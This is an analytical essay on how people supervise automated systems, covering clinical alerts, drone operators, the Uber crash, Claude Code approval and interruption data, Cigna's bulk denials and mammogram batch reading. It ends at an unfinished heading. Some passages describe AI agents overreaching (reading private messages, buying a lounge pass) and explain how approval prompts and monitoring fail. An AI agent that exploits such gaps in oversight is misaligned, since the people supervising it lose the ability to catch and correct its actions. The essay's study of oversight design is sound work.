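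A severe label does not guarantee that an alert gets attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital classed as "very severe", its top tier, between 2019 and 2021. A single combination of two blood thinners set off about half of them. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw a need to recommend something in only 3.2% of cases, so the prescribers were mostly right to override, and most of the top-tier alerts were false alarms.

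Making alerts less intrusive doesn't stop people from tiring of them either. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul whose system showed red, orange or blue messages beneath the prescription and never blocked it. Doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, which seemed low, but the rate began to climb after about a year, and it climbed more among doctors who received more alerts. Ancker and colleagues similarly found that clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them.

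Park and colleagues later found that the hospital's logs had recorded many overrides as acceptances. Doctors often deleted an order when an alert appeared and entered the same order again within 48 hours. Of 182 alerts in the study's sample logged as accepted, at least 155 were overrides. The researchers had picked alerts that doctors often overrode, so the correction for the whole hospital would presumably be smaller, but the 61.9% override rate is almost certainly too low.

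Better evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that raised alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. After the switch, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations, adjusting for differences between units and patients. The trial measured what patients received, which is more useful than counting clicks. However, four of the units had no interaction alerts before the switch, so the 12% reflects both the removal of alerts for lower-risk combinations and the introduction of alerts in units that had none.

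### AI Consult in Nairobi

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Clinical officers in Kenya see patients on their own after three years of training and an internship. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. She credited AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes as they type.

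Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, built AI Consult around three levels of alert (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications, the program sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which returns a color and a reason. Green appears as a checkmark, and yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge, but the clinician doesn't have to change anything.

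Penda set the thresholds by writing examples of each color into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert because no one can complete an examination without them. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but this produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. Although these alerts were reasonable, acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking more than the clinics could manage.

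Testing revealed smaller problems that adjusting a threshold would not have revealed. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of the next field before the clinician had finished writing it, which produced another red alert, and so on. An early version showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green checkmark so they would know they could continue.

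For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from late January to mid-April 2025. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the program, rated a sample of visits. From March onward, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 visits.

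At the start of the study, 45% of visits by clinicians with the program set off at least one red alert. If errors had been rare, most of these alerts would have been false, but errors in these clinics were common. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so a red alert was usually right. They also found treatment errors in 54% of the visits that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. The figure for green is more worrying, because it means that about a third of the treatment plans marked with a checkmark contained an error, in the judgment of physicians who often disagreed with one another.

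Accurate alerts were not enough to change what clinicians did. Penda ran the program invisibly for the other half of its staff so it could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first weeks, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then sent colleagues to coach the clinicians who saw the alerts and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. Their share fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%.

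The coaching may not account for all of the improvement, because Penda had also fixed delays that made the alerts arrive too late to be useful. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

A separate trial then tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 Penda patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Panel members, however, rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had AI Consult.

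The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2% (232 alerts). The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases, so at least 484 of those decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. In Seoul most alerts deserved to be ignored, whereas here the alerts were mostly sound and clinicians still often did only part of what they recommended. This may be partly because the trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

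### Letting users write the rules

Penda's staff chose the thresholds for their clinicians. The makers of AI agents often let users choose which actions need their approval, as Claude Code does with its allow-rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. They all supervised the same 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven overreached, including reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group answered a prompt for each action and caught about 60% of the overreach. The other two groups saw fewer prompts.

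One group had help from a language model, which let eight actions run and escalated ten. The other group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approval of every action | Model screening | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
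| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

When a model screened the actions, it escalated all seven overreaching ones and only three sound ones, so 70% of the prompts in that group were real alerts, compared with 39% in the group asked about every action. This is about as good as a risk score gets. Yet people in the screened group, who saw 10 prompts instead of 18, blocked no more of the overreach, and possibly less. Perhaps 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts would not have made people more attentive. Or perhaps people approved these actions because they didn't mind them. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, and 88% of the group asked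 about every action allowed it.

The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which only postpones the decision until a prompt appears. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

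When the prompts did appear, these participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Selection may explain part of this, since the strictest people would have written "never" and so seen fewer prompts. It can't explain all of it, because of all overreaching actions, including those that a rule blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% went through, compared with 40.3% for people who decided on each action individually. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

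Assignment to the groups was also only partly random. The first 100 people to submit results had been assigned at random, but after exclusions only 16 of them were in the group that wrote rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Later recruits were all put in the rules group to enlarge it. Leaving them out gives a similar result, with the rules group blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything. However, that estimate relies on only 16 people in the rules group, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

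If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a split of 34, 44 and 16 would be unlikely to happen by chance. One possible explanation for the group of 16 is that more people gave up when they had to write rules first. Those who finished might then differ from the people in the other groups, perhaps in patience or in how readily they agreed to things. The three groups also differed in when they made decisions and how many actions each decision covered, so the experiment compares whole designs and doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

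## Watching a system that rarely needs help

A program that filters out nearly all the questions leaves the reviewer with long stretches when nothing happens. Drone crews already work this way. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes eight-hour shifts in which operators typically see few events. Predator crews work shifts of up to 12 hours. Mary Cummings, an engineer who ran experiments on the problem at MIT, calls this kind of work "babysitting the automation" in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

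Mackworth's watchers saw a signal on his clock every few minutes, which is frequent compared with monitoring a drone that rarely needs help. They also had nothing else to do, whereas a drone operator can pick up a phone.

### Four hours with four drones

Hart's 2010 thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, supervised by Cummings, tested 30 people in a four-hour simulation. Each person supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched an area for targets, followed the ones they found and destroyed any hostile ones. The software decided which vehicle went where. The operator chose areas to search, identified each target, approved missile launches and answered occasional messages from a command center. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software also proposed a new schedule for the operator to accept or change.

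Participants had at most four targets to find in the four hours, two of them hostile. They sat three to a room, each on a separate mission, with snacks, magazines and internet access, and could bring books and phones. They knew a camera was recording them, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card.

The required tasks took 1.9% of the participants' time, or about four and a half minutes of the session. Participants spent 11.4% of their time working the controls, because they also added searches, asked for new schedules and edited targets without prompting. Those whom the software prompted every 30 minutes were as busy overall as those it prompted every 10.

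Even so, they spent only 34% of the session watching the simulation and doing nothing else. For another 22% they watched while eating, stretching or talking. For the remaining 44% they did not watch at all, and mostly used their phones, emailed, did homework or read books. The share of the session that individuals spent not watching ranged from 7% to 79%. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then leveled off.

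The change in reaction times is less clear. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the published account of the experiment, reports that reaction times to the software's prompts "generally decreased" over the four hours. Read literally, this means people got faster, perhaps because practice with the interface outweighed their fading attention. But the phrase appears alongside the decline in attention, so it may mean that their responses got worse. Hart also found that people with more required work reacted more slowly to search prompts and messages. That result is partly circular, since the measure of required work included how long each person took to do it.

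The eight best performers coped with the boredom in very different ways:

| Rank | Only watching | Watching while doing something else | Not watching | Working the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% | 12% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% | 9% |
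| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% | 17% |
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% | 11% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and rarely looked away. The man in second place scored almost as well despite spending about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. He broke off about once every 86 seconds to check his vehicles. Whenever he did, she turned to a project on her own laptop, and she did not make the top eight.

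Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. MIT News went further and suggested that distraction may improve performance. The experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't assign some participants to be distracted and others not. The participants who were best at destroying hostile targets spent 41% of their time not watching, compared with 56% for the worst. The second-place finisher does show that a person can look away a great deal and still do well if they look back often, though with four targets in four hours, he may also have been lucky.

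The effect of inattention can also be hard to see when the task is easy. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, an MIT doctoral thesis, found that lower attention was associated with worse performance, and that the drop in performance was larger when the task was difficult.

### Alerts at varying intervals

Cummings's laboratory then tried to produce the second-place finisher's habit on purpose. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students run the drone simulation for four hours on each of two days. On one of those days, the students heard doorbell-like chimes through wireless headphones. The chimes were unrelated to what the drones were doing. They became more and less frequent in a repeating cycle, modeled on how that finisher's attention had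 come and gone.

The chimes did not help overall. Scores were slightly lower with them, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some students found the chimes confusing because they were already looking at the screen and did not understand why the chimes were sounding.

These students needed little help staying attentive. They spent 12% of their time not watching, compared with 44% in the first experiment, and most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored. The exception was a student who spent 31% of his session with chimes not watching. His attention rose and fell with the number of chimes, and he scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that alerts can help people who are often distracted but may not suit those who can stay attentive.

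That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it depends on one person, and his score was lower with the chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so inexperience may be the reason. A better design would probably sound a chime only after the operator had ignored the screen for some time, so it wouldn't interrupt attentive operators. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work.

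### What a monitoring screen can do

An operator who returns to a screen has to work out what has changed since they last looked. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early to do this. A screen could make this faster by listing these changes, such as a new target or a vehicle that has dropped its task. This seems especially useful for someone who switches back and forth, though neither drone experiment compared displays.

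The screen can also mark anomalies, so the operator doesn't have to find them among hundreds of normal readings. As with approval prompts, most marks will be false alarms if real trouble is rare. The operator may also be tempted to stop examining unmarked readings.

A third possibility is to give the operator something to do. Hart's participants seemed to want this, since they made five times as much work for themselves as the mission required. People who spent more time at the controls found and destroyed targets faster. But their vehicles kept track of known targets less of the time, by about 0.64 percentage points for each extra percentage point of time at the controls. Hart's explanation is that the operators' changes interrupted the software's planning. The busier operators also gave less accurate answers to the command center's questions about the mission.

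Small tasks should therefore make the operator examine the system without disturbing it. The operator might answer an on-screen question about which target a vehicle is following or whether a fuel reading looks right. Cummings told MIT News that occasional busywork may help keep operators engaged. But people will presumably learn to click through pointless questions, as they do with approval prompts.

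Finally, a camera can track where the operator is looking and trigger an alarm when they look away for too long. The most obvious use is in cars, and the best-known argument for it comes from a crash.

### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber's design left emergency braking to the human operator in the driver's seat.

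The operator was looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

Time on watch does not explain her inattention well. The software had been driving for only 19 minutes, and the NTSB found that her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to Transport Topics, the crash came about 45 minutes into her shift, and an NTSB engineer attributed her behavior to "automation complacency". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, most of them minor. But Uber had 40 such cars in Tempe, so an operator could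 go many shifts without seeing a crash or incident.

A camera in the car recorded where the operator was looking, which helped investigators afterward, but it didn't alert her when she looked away from the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a site about human factors in accidents, calls that ranking surprising, because research shows that even short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle reduce vigilance. If almost anyone's attention would lapse in that job, the company that designed it seems at least as much at fault as the operator.

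The NTSB recommended that federal regulators check whether companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of the operator. An alarm that sounded after two or three seconds of looking down would have addressed this operator's behavior. But the crash can't show how well such alarms work in general, and the drone experiment suggests that gaze is an imperfect measure. Three of Hart's eight best performers gave the screen their undivided attention for less than a third of the session, so an alarm would have gone off constantly for them.

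They could afford to look away because little in the simulation demanded a response within seconds. Suppose a watcher glances briefly at a screen once every *T* seconds, and a problem remains correctable for *W* seconds after it appears. If the problem can start at any moment, then:

chance that a glance comes in time = *W* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

Someone who glanced once every 86 seconds would be certain to see a problem that stayed correctable for ten minutes. If it stayed correctable for only 5.6 seconds, the chance of seeing it in time would be about 7%, and lower after allowing time to brake. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A developer can undo a bad edit to a saved file hours later, but a command that deletes a database may leave no time to intervene. The developer has a chance to stop such a command only if the agent waits for consent before running it.

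### Do more interruptions mean better supervision?

A developer who turns off approval prompts has to watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people worked this way in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

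Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring", and argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The monitoring explanation is plausible, because experienced users would probably interrupt less if they had simply stopped paying attention.

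An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. If an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns and its user interrupts nine turns, the user may have caught anywhere from none to nine of the errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Only some of these interruptions involve a mistake by the agent, and no category separates out harmful actions. Claude, the model the agent runs on, sorted the interruptions into these categories.

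Some of the rise in interruptions may only reflect a change in how people make corrections. A developer can refuse a bad command when approval prompts are on, but has to interrupt it when they are off. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together, and that total may not have risen. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more human input even if they supervised no better.

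Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a developer can easily watch the screen for that long. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months before. Since most turns are short, an interruption rate averaged over all of them is weak evidence about the long ones, where watching is hardest. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, reports that more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision.

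Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Step-by-step oversight becomes rarer as the work gets harder to check, though people may supervise complex work in other ways, such as by testing the result.

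Agents can also ask for the user's attention. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Unlike the chimes in the drone experiment, these stops come with a question, so the user knows why their attention is needed. The stops don't help with mistakes the agent makes confidently, which the user still has to notice unprompted.

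### One person and several agents

Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that software engineers usually give an agent a limited task and stay nearby, "able to interrupt, but mostly not involved". An engineer in that position has time to start a second agent and then a third, which might also relieve the boredom of watching just one.

Hart compared the low-workload drone experiment with an earlier one in which the software prompted participants every 45 seconds and they were busy 30% to 70% of the time. In the low-workload experiment, more than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, and five of the 30 destroyed none. No one in the earlier experiment did either. Hart took this to mean that some people perform at their best when workload is low, while others perform at their worst.

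There is a simpler explanation. The quiet mission had two hostile targets and the busy one had five, and both a perfect score and a zero are much easier to get with two. If every participant in both experiments had a 60% chance of destroying each target, chance alone would produce these results:

| | Two targets | Five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys all of them | 0.6² = 36% | 0.6⁵ = 8% |
| Destroys none | 0.4² = 16% | 0.4⁵ = 1% |

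The figures for two targets almost exactly match what happened. With five targets, about two of the 31 people in the busier experiment should have had a perfect score, and none did, which is close. The comparison so far gives little reason to think a heavier workload makes people more or less reliable.

There is in any case a limit to how many agents one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that one operator can control several drones only if the automation responds quickly and also keeps the operator's workload manageable. Suppose each agent works alone for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of a person's attention. Each agent takes up a fraction *I* / (*N* + *I*) of the person's time, so:

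largest number of agents = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1

If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of review, one person can handle five agents. This schedule leaves the person no spare time and works only if the agents stop at evenly spaced intervals. Sometimes two or three will stop together, and the others must wait while the person reviews the first.

If the agents wait for consent, such a queue only causes delay. If they continue unless someone objects, all but one of them run unwatched at any moment. A supervisor who glances at one screen every 86 seconds, and rotates through five, sees each agent only about once every seven minutes. If an error stays correctable for two minutes, the supervisor has a 28% chance of looking in time, whereas a supervisor with a single agent would always look in time.

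## Reviewing in batches and the time allowed per case

Someone who supervises several agents can avoid switching between screens by letting the work pile up and reviewing it together. "Batching" can mean three practices. In bulk sign-off, the reviewer settles many unrelated cases with one click. In batch reading, the reviewer goes through similar cases in one uninterrupted sitting and decides each separately. In whole-work review, the reviewer judges a connected piece of work, such as a finished code change, instead of each step that produced it.

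In bulk sign-off, reviewers don't look at the cases, so they have no context, nothing to compare, and spend almost no time on each one. In batch reading, they see each case in context and can more easily compare it with others because they have just seen dozens of normal cases, but they gradually spend less time per case as the sitting goes on. Whole-work review adds context. A developer who sees `npm test` beside the agent's edit to the file that defines it is more likely to notice a problem than one who sees only the command. But if the piece of work is large, reviewers spend little time on each part.

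### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's doctors had signed the denial letter. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

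Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. When the two didn't match, the software sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed these denials in groups without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time". According to Cigna's documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

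That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes per file would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays, not whether the patient receives care.

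Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. An independent reviewer overturned van Terheyden's denial after seven months, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna, suggesting that the high rate of successful appeals meant patients were paying for care it should have covered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals probably overstates the error rate. Whatever the error rate, the catch rate was probably low if doctors didn't open the files, because they had almost no way to notice that the software was wrong.

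Bulk sign-off also changed which claims Cigna refused. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper than reviewing them. Bulk sign-off reduced that cost to almost nothing, so refusing small claims saved money. Alan Muney, who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

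### Reading mammograms in one sitting

The best evidence on batch reading comes from breast cancer screening. In England, two specialist readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Screening centers group the mammograms into batches covering about 35 women, and a reader normally finishes a batch without a break.

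Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers miss more cancers toward the end of a batch. The two readers worked in opposite orders for a randomly chosen half of the batches. If attention fades, this should help, because the women one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first. It made no difference among 1.19 million women. Readers working in opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women, and those using the same order found it in 0.87%. The recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, respectively.

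Individual readers did recall fewer women as they worked through a batch, with the rate falling from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the 40th case, but they found cancers at the same rate throughout.

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short to tire anyone. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the trial's records to examine longer sittings, in which readers saw up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. They also counted cancers that came to light within three years as misses. The share of cancers that readers caught did not fall significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a program that screens two million women a year, that difference in recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

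The recall rate rose again after a break. In Mackworth's clock test a rest restored accuracy, but here it mainly increased false alarms again. The 2024 study's explanation is that readers adopt a stricter criterion as they go on. They miss few additional cancers as a result, because at the start they recall many women who have only faint signs of cancer.

Norwegian data suggest a small loss in performance. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analyzed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The last two columns below show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from their estimates.

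| Position in the batch | Median reading time | Catch rate, *H* | False alarm rate, *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 35 seconds | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 23 seconds | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 0.33 |

On these figures, radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well at the 150th case as at the 10th, but they became less willing to raise a concern. The absolute catch rates are too high, because the study did not count cancers that both radiologists missed.

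Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but the performance of mammogram readers in England stayed steady over 200 cases, so repetition alone doesn't explain why people stop noticing errors. The readers are specialists whose whole task is to look for cancer, and they set their own pace. They also know that about one in a hundred of the women screened has it. The testers were trying to get coding work done and had little reason to expect a dangerous command.

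Radiologists seem to read mammograms better without interruption. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compared 9,832 examinations that radiologists read in batches with 49,496 read amid interruptions. They recalled 9.98% of the women whose examinations they read in batches and 11.3% of the others, with no significant difference in cancer detection. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

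One possible reason is that recent cases show the reader what normal looks like. In *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading*, Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024) found that the false alarm rate fell from 11.5% to 9.4% after three cases, after adjusting for differences between patients and times of day. That is too soon for fatigue to be the cause. They suggest that the reader's vision adapts to the images.

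The order of cases might also matter. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024), 13 radiologists read the same 150 examinations in three orders. They took 24.3 seconds per case when the images ran from the least dense breasts to the densest, compared with 27.9 in random order. Their overall accuracy score rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the share of cancers they caught stayed at 81%. Grouping images that a machine-learning model rated as similar did not improve accuracy and made reading slightly slower. Half of the women in this test had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

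An interface for AI agents could borrow the idea by listing, say, ten file deletions together, with a separate decision for each. A deletion outside the project folder might then stand out. This is only a guess based on a very different task, and the best list size would have to be found by testing. For one kind of breast MRI, which has more images per patient, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* found that accuracy tended to worsen when readers went beyond 50 scans in a batch.

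### Approving actions, plans and finished work

An agent's actions usually depend on one another, so reviewing them as a whole is often more useful than reviewing them as a list. The developer can do this before the work starts, by approving a plan, or after it ends.

| What the developer reviews | What they can judge | What they can miss | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | The command itself | How it combines with earlier steps | That action |
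| A plan | The overall approach | Departures from the plan | All of the work |
| Finished work | The actual result | Side effects that left no mark on the result | Use of the result, but not harm already done |

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single approval prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, and it may be right. Plans come up less often, and they concern choices that the developer cares about. But a rejection rate, like an approval rate, also depends on how many of the items are bad. Here are two invented cases that reproduce Anthropic's figures:

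| | Share that deserve rejection, *p* | Catch rate, *H* | False alarm rate, *F* | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 60% | 60% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Single prompts | 1% | 80% | 2.2% | 3% |

In this example, developers reject plans 13 times as often as prompts but are worse at catching bad plans than bad prompts. A rejected plan may not contain a mistake. The developer may have thought of something to add after reading it, and rejecting the plan is a natural way to continue the conversation. To find out whether people review plans better than prompts, someone would have to count how many faulty plans they approve.

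Even a careful review of a plan doesn't cover what the agent does next. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. For example, a plan that ends with "run the tests" looks fine whether or not the agent has changed what the test command does.

### Checking during a task or at the end

A developer can also check at a few points along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When participants checked only at the end, they usually looked at the final result, searched the agent's history for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there. In five of the 40 trials, they failed to identify an error. In three of these, they noticed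 that the result was wrong but overlooked the step where the agent first went wrong because they had expected it to correct itself.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the total time a person can expect to spend, based on how long each part of the routine takes and how likely each step is to be correct. Errors accumulate quickly over a long task. If an agent gets each step of an eight-step shopping task right 87.5% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or 34%.

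Suppose each step takes 20 seconds and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only after step 8, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, and the check after step 4 only adds time.

In the main experiment, 48 participants, mostly experienced users of language models, supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking video game. Each participant did each type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The two versions used different content but had the error in the same place. A seventh trial contained no error, so participants wouldn't expect one every time.

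Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

These results concern time and don't establish that people caught more errors, although 81% of participants believed that checkpoints reduced errors. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert, unlike a developer whose agent is nearly always right. In the model, the agent can redo any bad step, so a deleted database would count as a short delay. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

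### How volume uses up the time

Checkpoints reduce the number of decisions, but the total time for review is still limited. If a team shares its work evenly:

time per item = number of reviewers × time each has / number of items

Take five reviewers who each spend six hours a day reviewing, which gives them 1,800 minutes in total.

| Items per day | Time per item |
|---|---|
| 300 | 6 minutes |
| 3,000 | 36 seconds |
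| 30,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 90,000 | 1.2 seconds |

The English readers spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms, while the average in Cigna's documents was 1.2 seconds per case. The readers' example shows that half a minute can be enough for a trained specialist to answer one well-defined question, but it is probably not enough to work out what an unfamiliar script does.

A team with too many items can review all of them briefly or some of them properly. Suppose a proper review takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the team has 30 hours for 3,000 items, it can properly review 600 of them, picked at random, and catch 16% of all errors. Spending 36 seconds on every item is better only if a review that short catches more than 16%. If the 600 were chosen by a good risk score, they would contain a larger share of the errors, and the short reviews would have to catch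 more to be better. In practice an employer may make the choice by setting a speed quota, as some do for content moderators. Bulk sign-off makes the choice hard to see, because the records show a human decision on every item.

### Maven in the Iran war

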